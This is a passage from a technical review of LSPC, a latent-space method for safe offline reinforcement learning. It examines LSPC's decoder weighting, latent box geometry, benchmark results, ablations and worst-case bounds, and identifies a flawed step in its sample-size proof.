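The idea comes from *PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020), a method for keeping a policy near its data in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, without a safety constraint. Earlier methods penalized the policy's distance from the behaviour policy, but this penalty competes with reward during training and discourages rare actions even if they are good. Suppose 95 percent of the recorded drivers braked behind a slow lorry and 5 percent changed lanes without trouble. A policy that always changes lanes has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\log 20 \approx 3$ from the data, although the recordings show how to do it.

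PLAS first trains a decoder on all the recorded actions and then freezes it. It then trains a latent policy $z = \pi(s)$, which outputs a code $z$ for each state. A critic estimates the value of the decoded action, and training shifts the latent policy toward codes with higher values. By default, each number in the code must lie between −2 and 2, a range that covers most codes the decoder receives during training. The policy can choose any code within that range, so it can always change lanes if that is the best action.

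BCQ, the method behind the BCQ-Lag baseline, has the same kind of decoder but draws its codes at random, slightly adjusts the resulting actions, and takes the best one. It is therefore less likely than LSPC to find an action that is rare in the data. CPQ also trains such a model, but only to recognize unfamiliar actions.

Zhou and colleagues tested PLAS on a real robot on the task of sliding its gripper along the edge of a cloth, using about 7,000 recorded steps from an earlier training run and five expert demonstrations. PLAS performed about as well as the expert, while behaviour cloning failed. In simulation, PLAS did well on data that mixed a mediocre policy with an expert one. On a two-legged walker, it scored 89.6, where 100 is roughly expert level, against 57.5 for BCQ. With walker data from only the mediocre policy, PLAS scored 44.6, the lowest of the four methods compared. Allowing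 small changes to the decoded action raised this to 66.9, so confining a policy to the decoder's actions can also reduce its performance.

They also tested limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 on the codes. A limit of 2 worked well in most cases, and 0.5 was best on two datasets. LSPC usually sets its limit at 0.25, lower than any of the values they tested.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

PLAS and LSPC both get their decoder from a conditional variational autoencoder. It consists of two networks. The encoder $q(z|s,a)$ takes a recorded state and action and outputs a normal distribution over codes. The decoder $p(a|s,z)$ takes the state and a code drawn from that distribution, and tries to reconstruct the action. Training maximizes the right-hand side of

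$$\log p(a|s) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|s,a)}\big[\log p(a|s,z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|s,a)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the recorded action. Computing it directly would require integrating over all codes, so training maximizes a lower bound instead. The first term of the bound rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pulls the encoder's distributions toward a fixed standard normal prior $p(z)$, where each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

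The second term should make the codes of the recorded actions together roughly fill the prior. Without it, the encoder could place the code for each recorded action far from the others, leaving the codes in between meaningless. After training, a code drawn from the prior decodes to an action that resembles the data for that state.

The second term also puts a price on information. If the encoder outputs mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$ in one coordinate, that coordinate contributes

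$$\tfrac12\left(m^2 + v^2 - 1 - \ln v^2\right)$$

to the divergence. With $m = 1$ and $v = 0.2$ this is about 1.63. It is zero if the encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whatever the action was, but then the coordinate tells the decoder nothing. A coordinate is worth using only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs. Models of this kind therefore often leave some coordinates unused, which matters when we come to measure LSPC's safe region.

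### Learning values from recorded actions only

LSPC needs critics for both reward and cost, and it trains them by implicit Q-learning, the method of Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. To avoid evaluating unrecorded actions, the method adds a second network $V(s)$, which estimates the value of a state from recorded actions alone. The two losses are

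$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_\xi\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\big], \qquad L_\xi(u) = |\xi-\mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2,$$

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\big(r+\gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\big].$$

$L_\xi$ is the lopsided squared error used earlier for the hazard critic, with the weighting reversed. When $\xi$ is above 0.5, $V(s)$ settles above the average value instead of below it. Suppose three of four recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and the fourth is worth 10. The average is 2.5, but the estimate is about 4.4 with $\xi = 0.7$, 7.5 with $\xi = 0.9$ and about 9.7 with $\xi = 0.99$. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the highest value among the recorded actions as $\xi$ approaches 1.

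Implicit Q-learning uses separate networks for $Q$ and $V$ because applying the lopsided error directly to observed outcomes would overvalue actions that sometimes turn out well by luck. For example, if an overtaking manoeuvre is worth 10 half the time and −10 otherwise, its average value is 0, but the lopsided error with $\xi = 0.7$ gives it a value of 4. $Q$ therefore averages over outcomes with an ordinary squared error, and $V$ applies the lopsided error across actions. In a cost critic, the same separation prevents a risky action from being rated safe just because it sometimes causes no harm.

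*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that an offline method can improve on its data without maximizing over actions the data do not support. Newer latent policies still use the technique. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) gives 0.7 as the typical value of $\xi$, which LSPC also uses.

### Cloning the better actions more strongly

Implicit Q-learning produces critics but no policy. Kostrikov and colleagues get one by advantage-weighted regression, which clones recorded actions with unequal weights:

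$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\exp\big(\zeta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))\big)\,\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The difference $Q-V$ is the advantage of the action. At $\zeta = 0$, all weights equal 1 and the formula reduces to behaviour cloning. As $\zeta$ grows, the recorded actions with the highest advantage get most of the weight. With $\zeta = 2$, an action whose $Q$ is 1 higher than another's in the same state gets 7.4 times the weight.

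The exponential comes from the penalized problem behind TraC's score, whose solution multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(A^*/\alpha)$. If the behaviour policy is the reference, weighting the recorded actions by this factor makes them resemble a sample from that solution, with $\zeta = 1/\alpha$. Supervised learning can then fit a policy to them. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) introduced this procedure for a learner that was still collecting data, and computed the advantage from recorded returns instead of a $Q$ network.

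*Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL* (Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) combined this weighting with the design of PLAS. Its method, LAPO, first trains the autoencoder mainly on actions with high reward advantages, so that random codes already decode to good actions. It then trains a latent policy to improve on those actions. On data from mixed sources, LAPO outperformed the next best method by 49 percent on average. LSPC has a similar structure but uses cost to train the autoencoder and reward to train the network that chooses the codes.

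### Training the decoder on low-cost actions

Koirala and colleagues, who presented LSPC at the ICLR conference in 2025, train a reward critic and a cost critic by implicit Q-learning. They then multiply the autoencoder's objective for each recorded action by the weight

$$w_c(s,a) = \exp\big(\lambda\,(V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a))\big).$$

$Q_c$ estimates the discounted future cost after the action, and $V_c$ estimates the same for the state. They are subtracted in the opposite order from the reward estimates, so actions with lower estimated cost get larger weights. $\lambda$ is fixed, at 2 in the experiments, and weights are capped at 200.

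The table shows the weights for three states, each with two equally common recorded actions. $V_c$ follows from the published loss with $\xi = 0.7$.

| State | Estimated costs $Q_c$ | $V_c$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 and 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 and 0.25 |
| Slow lorry ahead | 2 and 12 | 5 | 200 (reduced from 403) and 0.0000008 |
| Collision no longer avoidable | 30 and 31 | 30.3 | 1.8 and 0.25 |

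Behind the lorry, the costly action gets so little weight that it has almost no effect on training. The actions recorded in light traffic get the same weights as those recorded before the unavoidable collision, because each weight compares an action only with others recorded in the same state. The decoder therefore learns to produce the safer of the recorded actions, which may still be dangerous.

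How often the decoder produces an action also depends on how common that action is in the data. Suppose 90 percent of the drivers in light traffic chose the action with cost 2 and 10 percent chose the action with cost 1. Each example of the lower-cost action would count 7.4 times as much, but these examples would still make up only 45 percent of the weighted data, so the decoder would produce the higher-cost action more than half the time.

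On the MetaDrive driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues add an absolute threshold, setting the weight to zero for transitions whose estimated cost value exceeds 0.02, apparently whether the estimate comes from $Q_c$ or $V_c$. With their discount of 0.99, a collision that has a cost of 1 and is certain to happen within about 390 steps is enough to exceed this threshold. The decoder therefore learns almost entirely from driving with no foreseeable violation. However, it gets no training in states where every estimate is above the threshold, so its behavior in an emergency depends on how the network generalizes from safe driving.

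Koirala and colleagues write that the cost critic's asymmetric error discourages underestimating cost, but their printed formula does the opposite. It weights errors more heavily when $V_c$ lies above the cost of a recorded action, so $V_c$ settles toward the low end of those costs. In the lorry state, $V_c$ is 5, while the average cost is 7. The formula makes sense for a policy that minimizes cost, since $V_c$ then approximates the cost a careful driver would incur from that state on. In practice, they take the higher of two cost networks' estimates, which pushes the estimate up.

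The estimate can be too low for a policy that is also trained to maximize reward. Suppose tailgating the lorry is safe only if the driver brakes promptly at the next step, and the recorded drivers mostly did. The critic gives tailgating a low cost because its estimate is based on careful driving afterwards. A policy that tailgates and then keeps its speed will have a higher cost than the critic estimated.

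### Two policies from one decoder

The simpler policy, LSPC-S, needs no further training and does not use the reward critic. In each state it draws a random code with every coordinate between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and the decoder turns the code into an action. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, codes come from a small box around the centre of the prior. Koirala and colleagues expect actions from this region to be more typical of the decoder's training data, and so safer, than actions from the prior as a whole.

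LSPC-O adds reward. It trains a second encoder $\mu(z|s)$, which sees only the state and outputs a code. A squashing function, tanh, keeps each coordinate within $\pm\epsilon$. The loss is

$$L_\mu = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D,\; z\sim\mu(z|s)}\big[\exp\big(\zeta\,(Q_r(s,a)-V_r(s))\big)\,\log p(a|s,z)\big].$$

The decoder stays frozen, so training can change only the choice of code. When the policy runs, the second encoder maps the state to a code, and the decoder produces the action.

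LSPC-O's loss trains the policy to find codes that reproduce recorded actions with high reward advantages. This differs slightly from the goal Koirala and colleagues describe, which is to find the code whose decoded action has the highest estimated reward. PLAS and LAPO do train the policy to maximize the critic's estimate for the decoded action. LSPC-O's training never evaluates the reward critic on an unrecorded action, so the critic's errors on such actions cannot steer the policy toward them.

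The recorded actions in this loss include unsafe ones. If keeping speed behind the lorry earned more reward than braking, it gets a larger weight, and training pushes the second encoder toward codes that imitate it. The loss has no cost term, so LSPC-O is safe here only if no code in the box decodes to keeping speed, or to a similar action that would also cause a collision. Koirala and colleagues acknowledge that the second encoder can exploit inaccuracies in the decoder to gain reward, which can lead to unfamiliar or unsafe actions. LSPC-S does not search for such inaccuracies, although its random codes can still land on one.

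### A method without a cost limit

Koirala and colleagues include the cost limit $\kappa$ in their formal problem, but not in any of LSPC's losses. LSPC trains its decoder to imitate low-cost actions, then searches for high-reward actions within a fixed distance of the centre of the latent space. Limits of 10 and 40 therefore produce the same policy. Unlike TraC, LSPC needs no retraining for a new limit, but it also cannot use a looser limit to earn more reward. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, this won't be visible during training.

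The main control is $\epsilon$. Raising it widens the box, which gives LSPC-O more actions to choose from and tends to raise both reward and cost. An operator can change $\epsilon$ for LSPC-S at any time, since it affects only the random draw. Changing it for LSPC-O requires retraining the second encoder with the new value, but not the critics or the decoder.

No formula gives the $\epsilon$ that keeps the cost below a given limit, and Koirala and colleagues name this as a key limitation. Such a formula is difficult to find partly because the same $\epsilon$ can allow different ranges of actions in different states. Suppose that in one state the decoder steers at $0.1 + 0.2z$, because safe drivers there differed little. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the policy can steer between 0.05 and 0.15. In another state, safe drivers differed more and the decoder steers at $0.1 + 0.6z$. The same $\epsilon$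 then allows steering between −0.05 and 0.25. Whether either range is safe also depends on the road, which $\epsilon$ doesn't measure.

In the experiments, LSPC-O used $\epsilon = 0.25$ on most tasks and 0.6 on seven of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. Koirala and colleagues say they relaxed the restriction on those seven to improve performance against the baselines, since the method's cost was below the limit. They needed a simulator to know this, so choosing $\epsilon$ from recorded data alone is as difficult as choosing TraC's settings.

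### How much of the prior the box contains

Koirala and colleagues describe the box as a high-probability region of the prior. In one dimension this would be a reasonable description, because about 20 percent of a standard normal distribution lies between −0.25 and 0.25. But their codes have 32 dimensions, and a code is in the box only if all 32 coordinates are within the limit. The probability of that is

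$$0.197^{32} \approx 3\times10^{-23}.$$

Sampling codes from the prior until one landed in the box would take about $4\times10^{22}$ draws, so the program has to restrict the coordinates directly.

The corners of the box, its farthest points, are only $0.25\sqrt{32} \approx 1.4$ from the centre. A typical code drawn from the prior is about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ from the centre, and 99 percent of codes are between 3.9 and 7.5 from it. The next table compares LSPC's two settings with PLAS's default limit of 2, all for 32 dimensions.

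| Limit on each coordinate | Share of one coordinate's distribution | Share of the whole prior | Distance of the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | $3\times10^{-23}$ | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 45% | $9\times10^{-12}$ | 3.4 |
| 2 | 95% | 23% | 11.3 |

To hold half of the prior, the box would need a limit of about 2.3.

The box does have high density, meaning probability per unit of volume. The density of a standard normal distribution is greatest at the centre, and even at the corners of the smaller box it is 37 percent of that maximum. At a distance of 5.7 from the centre, it is about one ten-millionth of the maximum. Nearly all codes still lie near that distance, because in 32 dimensions there is far more volume there than near the centre.

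This matters because a decoder is reliable only for codes like those it was trained on. If the encoder's codes matched the prior in all 32 dimensions, the decoder would almost never have trained on a code from the box, so it would be interpolating between distant examples there. The result could still be a good action, but the prior's density would not be a reason to trust it.

However, the encoder's actual codes may not match the prior. Koirala and colleagues multiply the divergence term by 0.5, which weakens the pull toward the prior, and the codes could cluster closer to the centre or farther away. Some coordinates are also probably unused, because a MetaDrive action consists of only two numbers and the decoder may need only a few coordinates to reconstruct it. It would learn to ignore the others, and restricting them would have no effect. If only two coordinates carry information, the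 box contains about 4 percent ($0.197^2$) of the prior over those coordinates, and the decoder was trained on many similar codes. With four coordinates the share is about 0.15 percent, and with eight it is about 2 in a million. A plot of the encoder's codes for the training data would show how many coordinates are in use and how many codes fall inside the box.

Even if they do fall inside, codes near the centre are not necessarily safe. The training loss gives costly actions less weight, but it doesn't push their codes outward. A code's distance from the centre reflects how unusual the action is in the weighted data. Shrinking the box removes unusual actions first, which makes the policy safer if the typical actions are the safe ones. In the light-traffic example, the more costly action made up 55 percent of the weighted data, so the centre could well decode to it.

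### When the centre lies between two safe actions

The box is most likely to work as intended if the safe actions in a state form a single group. Codes near the centre then decode to actions near the middle of that group. If there are two groups, as when a driver can pass an obstacle on either side, an action midway between them can be the worst choice.

Chen and colleagues motivate LAPO with such a case, a simple navigation task in which the recorded actions go either left or right around an obstacle. They fitted an ordinary Gaussian policy to these actions by advantage-weighted regression. The policy spread its probability over both groups and the gap between them, and most of its actions led to a collision. A decoder can represent both groups, and most of LAPO's actions belonged to one or the other. But that result does not show what a decoder produces when its codes must stay close to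 the centre.

Suppose safe drivers steer at −0.5 or 0.5, equally often, and any value between −0.25 and 0.25 hits the obstacle. One coordinate of the code carries the choice. A natural arrangement assigns negative codes to the left and positive codes to the right, for instance

$$a = 0.5\tanh(kz),$$

where $k$ determines how abruptly the decoder switches sides. Because the decoder is a continuous function, some codes near zero must decode to driving straight ahead. The table gives the share of random codes that cause a collision.

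| Decoder | Whole prior | $\epsilon = 0.6$ | $\epsilon = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt switch, $k = 10$ | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| Gradual switch, $k = 2$ | 22% | 48% | 100% |

Tightening the restriction makes LSPC-S more dangerous in this state, although $\epsilon$ is meant to make it safer. The failure isn't inevitable, because the autoencoder could place both groups on the same side of the centre or assign most of the central codes to one of them. But the prior is symmetric around zero, so two equally common groups can easily end up on opposite sides.

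LSPC-O's loss may lead it straight into the obstacle, even though the abrupt decoder lets it choose a side (a code of 0.25 decodes to a steering value of 0.49). Suppose both sides earn the same reward, and the decoder's log-probability is a negative squared distance, as in TraC. A code that decodes to 0.5 matches half of the recorded actions exactly and misses the other half by 1, for an average squared error of 0.5. A code that decodes to 0 misses every action by 0.5, for an average of 0.25. The loss is therefore lowest for the code that steers into the obstacle. Letting the second encoder output a distribution over codes doesn't help, because the average loss is still lowest when all the probability is on that one code.

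With $\zeta = 2$, the decoded action clears the obstacle once the estimated reward on one side is about 0.55 higher than on the other, because that side then gets more than three times the weight. For smaller differences, LSPC-O has the same problem that Chen and colleagues found in the Gaussian policy, because it uses weighted regression to fit a single choice to two groups.

PLAS and LAPO would handle this state better than LSPC-O if their critics were accurate. Their latent policies favor decoded actions with high estimated values, so they would steer to one side if the critic assigned a low value to driving into the obstacle. But no recorded driver drove straight ahead, so the critic has to extrapolate that value, and an error could lead these policies into the obstacle too. LSPC-O doesn't use the critic's estimate for the missing action, so it avoids errors in that estimate but can't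 benefit when the estimate is correct.

An engineer can check for this failure without running the policy. For each recorded state, the engineer would decode codes from across the box and measure how far each resulting action is from the nearest low-cost action recorded in similar states. A large distance would mean that the box includes a code for an action no safe driver took in such states. Small distances would be reassuring only for states like the recorded ones, and the policy may drive the car into different states.

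## What LSPC's experiments and proofs establish

LSPC-O's average cost stays within the limit on all 28 tasks that Koirala and colleagues report. These are the nine MetaDrive tasks, the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks and 11 of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks. The table gives normalized reward followed by normalized cost, averaged in the usual way for DSRL.

| Method | MetaDrive | SafetyGymnasium (11 tasks) | BulletSafetyGym |
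|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC-O | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
| LSPC-S | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.04 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.03 |
| CDT | 0.42 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 1.04 |
| BC-Safe | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.82 |

The missing SafetyGymnasium tasks are the eight with a point robot and the two in which a car drives in circles. Leaving out the circle tasks may make LSPC's results look better, because none of the eight methods in TraC's comparison met the limit on either one.

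### Where LSPC gains and where it doesn't

The clearest gain is on the driving tasks, where LSPC-O earns more reward than FISOR, CDT and BC-Safe on all nine. TraC's average reward on these tasks was 0.53. LSPC-S doesn't use the reward critic and still averages 0.67, so most of LSPC's advantage doesn't come from optimizing reward. The second encoder adds only 0.05 to the reward and raises the cost from 0.17 to 0.29. LSPC-S probably does so much better than BC-Safe because its decoder can learn from the safe parts of every drive, including drives that later exceeded the cost limit.

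The SafetyGymnasium average combines two very different results:

| Method | Six car tasks | Five tasks with a speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC-O | 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.14 |
| FISOR | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.46 / 0.14 |
| CDT | 0.33 / 1.22 | 0.81 / 0.41 |
| BC-Safe | 0.11 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.52 |

On the car tasks, FISOR has a higher average reward and a lower average cost than LSPC-O. On the two button-pressing tasks, LSPC-O's normalized rewards are −0.01 and −0.12, so on average it collects less reward than the worst recorded trajectory. It stays within the cost limit but achieves nothing useful. FISOR and BC-Safe also get rewards close to zero on these tasks. CDT gets 0.21 and 0.13, but its cost is about 1.6 times the limit.

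LSPC-O meets the cost limit on all five tasks with a speed limit. It stays far below the cost limit on the swimming and cheetah tasks, both of which TraC fails. CDT also meets the cost limit on all five tasks and earns slightly more reward than LSPC-O.

LSPC-O's reward on BulletSafetyGym is close to BC-Safe's, but its cost is a quarter as high. CDT meets the cost limit on five of the eight tasks and gets more reward than LSPC-O on all five. LSPC-O's advantage over CDT in this suite is therefore that it meets the limit more reliably.

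### Costs at the strictest limit

Because LSPC trains without a cost limit, the evaluation should be dividing the cost of the same policies by three different limits. This makes it possible to work back from the published average to the actual cost. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, a cost of $C$ gives an average normalized cost of

$$\frac{C}{3}\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{40}\right) \approx 0.058\,C .$$

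On SafetyGymnasium the limits are twice as high, so the factor is 0.029.

LSPC-O's normalized cost of 0.60 on DroneCircle therefore corresponds to an actual cost of 10.3, and its 0.62 on CarPush2 to 21.3. These slightly exceed the strictest limits of 10 and 20. On the other 26 tasks, the average cost is within the strictest limit, although one of the hard driving tasks comes close at 9.8. Meeting the strictest limit on 26 of 28 tasks is a stronger result than the published averages alone would establish. The same policies would meet limits half as high as the strictest ones on 15 of the 28 tasks. An operator with such a limit would have to lower $\epsilon$, which shrinks the latent box, and accept less reward.

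### The choice of checkpoint

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) compare LSPC with their own method in *Beyond Hard Constraints*. They say LSPC's published scores come from the best checkpoint (saved copy of the policy), with a test every 20,000 steps over a million steps of training. This isn't the standard way to evaluate on DSRL.

A run of that length has 50 checkpoints, and an offline user couldn't safely run 50 policies to choose one. If a policy's cost fluctuates between 5 and 15 during training and the limit is 10, the best checkpoint will look safe even if the final policy isn't. Koirala and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier publications, so the comparison may favour LSPC. The size of the effect of checkpoint selection is unknown. It probably matters less where LSPC's cost is far below the limit, but it could still have raised the reported rewards.

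Brahmanage and Kumar also object that training a generative model adds substantial computation. Koirala and colleagues found that a million training steps of LSPC took about 3.5 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, which is similar to CPQ and about six times as long as behaviour cloning.

### When the conservative policy is less safe

Koirala and colleagues present LSPC-S as the conservative policy, suitable when safety matters more than reward. On average, it has a lower cost than LSPC-O on MetaDrive and BulletSafetyGym. But LSPC-O has the lower cost on eight of the 28 tasks, including all three medium driving tasks.

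LSPC-S and LSPC-O differ most on Walker2dVelocity, where a two-legged robot walks under a speed limit. LSPC-S has a normalized cost of 1.28 and LSPC-O has 0.02. The actual costs are about 44 and less than 1, so LSPC-S exceeds two of the three limits. LSPC-S also earns less reward, 0.56 against 0.76. On HopperVelocity, the one-legged version of the task, LSPC-S has a normalized cost of 0.39 and a reward of 0.26, while LSPC-O has 0.00 and 0.69.

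One possible reason is that LSPC-S draws a new random code at every step. Small variations in steering do little harm when driving, but a walking robot needs a coordinated sequence of movements. LSPC-O chooses its codes with a trained network, which may produce a steadier gait. Koirala and colleagues don't test this explanation. A simple test would be to replace the random code with a fixed one, such as the centre of the box.

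The LSPC paper also describes LSPC-S as a backup that is always available alongside LSPC-O. The walker results show that an operator shouldn't switch to the backup without testing it first.

### How the reward-seeking encoder finds costly actions

Koirala and colleagues varied $\epsilon$, which sets the size of the latent box, on the easiest driving task. As $\epsilon$ increased, LSPC-O earned progressively more reward than LSPC-S, but its cost also rose, often disproportionately. LSPC-S stayed safe even with less restrictive settings. Each setting produced a policy that was safe under some of the three cost limits.

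Changing $\lambda$, which controls how strongly the decoder's training favours low-cost actions, produced the same pattern. The experiments used values of 1, 2 and 4 on two BulletSafetyGym tasks, CarRun and BallCircle. LSPC-S was safe at every value and earned more reward at lower ones, especially on BallCircle. With a low $\lambda$, LSPC-O also earned more reward, but its cost increased and could exceed the limit.

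The LSPC paper attributes the extra cost to the second encoder exploiting errors in the decoder. This could well happen, but the results for $\lambda$ suggest another cause too. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the decoder reproduce more of the costly recorded actions, without necessarily making it less accurate.

Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions with estimated costs of 1 and 2. If the decoder reproduces the weighted data exactly, random codes from the whole prior lead to the costlier action this often:

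| $\lambda$ | Weight of the cheaper action relative to the other | Share of the costlier action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 55 | 2% |

A policy that draws codes at random takes the costlier action only occasionally. If that action earns more reward and a code for it lies inside the box, LSPC-O can take it every time. The action is in the data and the decoder reproduces it correctly, so a more accurate decoder would not solve the problem. An engineer could distinguish this cause from decoder errors by measuring how far LSPC-O's costly actions are from the recorded ones. Large distances would point to decoder errors.

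Raising $\lambda$ removes more of the costly actions, but it also makes training more sensitive to errors in the critic. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of an update with exponential weights grows exponentially with the error in the estimated advantage. For example, if the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 and LSPC didn't cap the weights, the errors alone would reduce the effective sample size to 78 percent of the number of examples at $\lambda = 1$, 37 percent at $\lambda = 2$ and 2 percent at $\lambda = 4$. A cap limits this effect, but Keswani and colleagues note that training then can't distinguish between actions whose weights have reached the cap.

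### The expectile and the reversed roles

Another test replaced the asymmetric error in the critics ($\xi = 0.7$) with an ordinary squared error ($\xi = 0.5$). LSPC-S remained safe and earned more reward, but LSPC-O had a higher cost. This again suggests that a decoder can be safe when its codes are random but not when they are chosen to maximize reward.

As the previous section showed, the printed formula for the asymmetric error lowers the estimated cost of a state, although Koirala and colleagues call this error the more conservative choice. A change in the overall level of the estimates, in either direction, would not explain the result because it has little effect on the weights. The test shows that LSPC-O is sensitive to $\xi$, but the reason is unclear.

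In the last ablation, Koirala and colleagues reversed the roles of the two networks, training the decoder on high-reward actions and the second encoder to reduce cost. They ran this version for 300,000 steps on HalfCheetahVelocity. With a small box, the encoder did not learn to reduce cost effectively. A larger box let it reduce cost somewhat, but the reward fell.

This is the expected result if the decoder determines most of the behaviour and the encoder can only adjust it. Training the decoder on low-cost actions makes careful behaviour the default, and a small box then limits how far maximizing reward can move the policy away from it. In the reversed version, a small box keeps the policy close to fast running. The evidence comes from only one task, but it supports the order LSPC uses.

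### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Koirala and colleagues also tested whether LSPC stays safe on roads that differ from those in its training data. They trained one policy on the easiest driving task, with a straight road, a curve and light traffic. They trained another on the hardest, with a T-junction, an exit ramp, a roundabout and dense traffic. Both policies then drove in other combinations of road and traffic without further training.

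The policies trained on the hardest and easiest tasks both stayed within all three cost limits in every combination. The policy from the hardest task earned more reward on easier roads than on the roads it was trained on. The policy from the easiest task earned less reward in denser traffic and on more complex roads, and its reward fell more on medium roads than on hard ones.

This is useful evidence because the simple training route had no junctions, but the simulator, the definition of cost and the number and width of the lanes stayed the same. Koirala and colleagues ran only 20 episodes per combination. A kind of accident that happens in one episode out of 20 on average would not appear in 36 percent of tests this size.

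### Two worst-case bounds

Besides these experiments, Koirala and colleagues offer mathematical guarantees. Let $\pi_s$ be the safe policy, which draws codes from the whole prior and decodes them. Let $\pi$ be the trained policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy that respects the cost limit. The guarantees rest on two assumptions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s) \le \delta_1, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*) \le \delta_2 .$$

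The first assumption is that searching for reward moves the policy only a limited distance from the safe policy. The second is more demanding, because it requires that the safe policy already be close to the best policy.

The proof converts these divergences into total variation distances. The total variation distance between two policies in a state is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of actions. It is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the distance between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ is at most $\sqrt{\delta_1/2}+\sqrt{\delta_2/2}$ on average. A small difference at each step also leads the two policies into different states, and the effect accumulates over the episode. The final bound on the excess cost is

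$$V_c^\pi - \kappa \;\le\; \frac{2C_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\delta_1}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2}{2}}\right),$$

where $C_m$ is the highest possible cost of a single step. The bound on lost reward has the same form, with the highest reward of a step in place of $C_m$.

LSPC uses a discount of 0.99, which makes the factor in front of the brackets $20{,}000\,C_m$. But even a policy that incurs the maximum cost at every step has a discounted cost of only

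$$C_m\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = 100\,C_m .$$

The bound is therefore informative only if the expression in brackets is below 0.005. If the two divergences are equal, each must be below about $1.25\times10^{-5}$. Both would have to be below $1.25\times10^{-9}$ to guarantee an excess of at most $C_m$, the cost of one bad step.

For two Gaussian steering policies with the same spread, a divergence of $1.25\times10^{-5}$ means that their average steering values differ by 0.5 percent of a standard deviation. LSPC's box alone can create a far larger divergence. Suppose each value of one code coordinate decodes to a different action, with no added noise. Drawing this coordinate uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25, instead of from the standard normal prior, produces a divergence of about 1.6, which is 130,000 times too large for the bound to be informative.

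The second assumption can fail. If the best policy always brakes behind a slow lorry and the safe policy keeps its speed one time in 100, then $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_s\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is infinite, because the best policy never takes an action that the safe policy sometimes takes. The experiments also count against it. LSPC-S is the restricted version of the safe policy, and on HopperVelocity it earns 0.26 while LSPC-O earns 0.69. If the safe policy were almost identical to the best one, there would be little reason to train a second encoder.

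The factor is large because small errors can accumulate this way in the worst case. If a car has a 1 in 400 chance at each step of leaving the road, and then incurs the maximum cost forever, its expected discounted cost is about $20\,C_m$. The same calculation gives a bound of $50\,C_m$. The bound is pessimistic mainly because most mistakes aren't permanent, and a driver can usually recover from a small steering error.

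Koirala and colleagues argue that their bounds are tighter than earlier ones, which used the behaviour policy instead of the safe policy. This is plausible, since the safe policy should be closer to the best one. But even a much tighter bound can still exceed $100\,C_m$.

### Errors in the sample-size theorem

In two further theorems, Koirala and colleagues conclude that the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$ as the number of samples $N$ grows. With unlimited data, the policy would then satisfy the cost limit. The printed proof doesn't establish this. The objections below come from checking its equations, not from a published critique or review, and apply to the June 2025 version, the latest revision.

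The first problem concerns which states count. The earlier bound measures the policy's error in the states that the best policy visits, but the dataset contains the states that the recorded drivers visited. To switch from one to the other, the proof uses

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_b}}\!\left[\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^{\pi_b}(s)}\,e(s)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_b}}\big[e(s)\big].$$

Here $d^{\pi^*}(s)$ and $d^{\pi_b}(s)$ are the shares of time that the best policy and the behaviour policy spend in state $s$, and $e(s)$ is the total variation distance between the trained policy and the best one. Koirala and colleagues justify the step by noting, correctly, that the ratio of the two shares averages 1 over the data, but the inequality doesn't follow from this.

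Suppose nearly all recorded drivers took a main road, but the best policy nearly always takes a bypass. The trained policy drives perfectly on the main road and completely wrongly on the bypass.

| State | Share of the data | Share under the best policy | Ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| Bypass | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 | 1 |

The ratio averages $0.99\times0.0101 + 0.01\times99 = 1$, as it should. But the left side of the inequality is 0.99 and the right side is 0.01. The step would be valid if the errors were no larger where the ratio is high. In practice they are likely to be larger there, because a high ratio means the data contain few examples of a state the policy visits.

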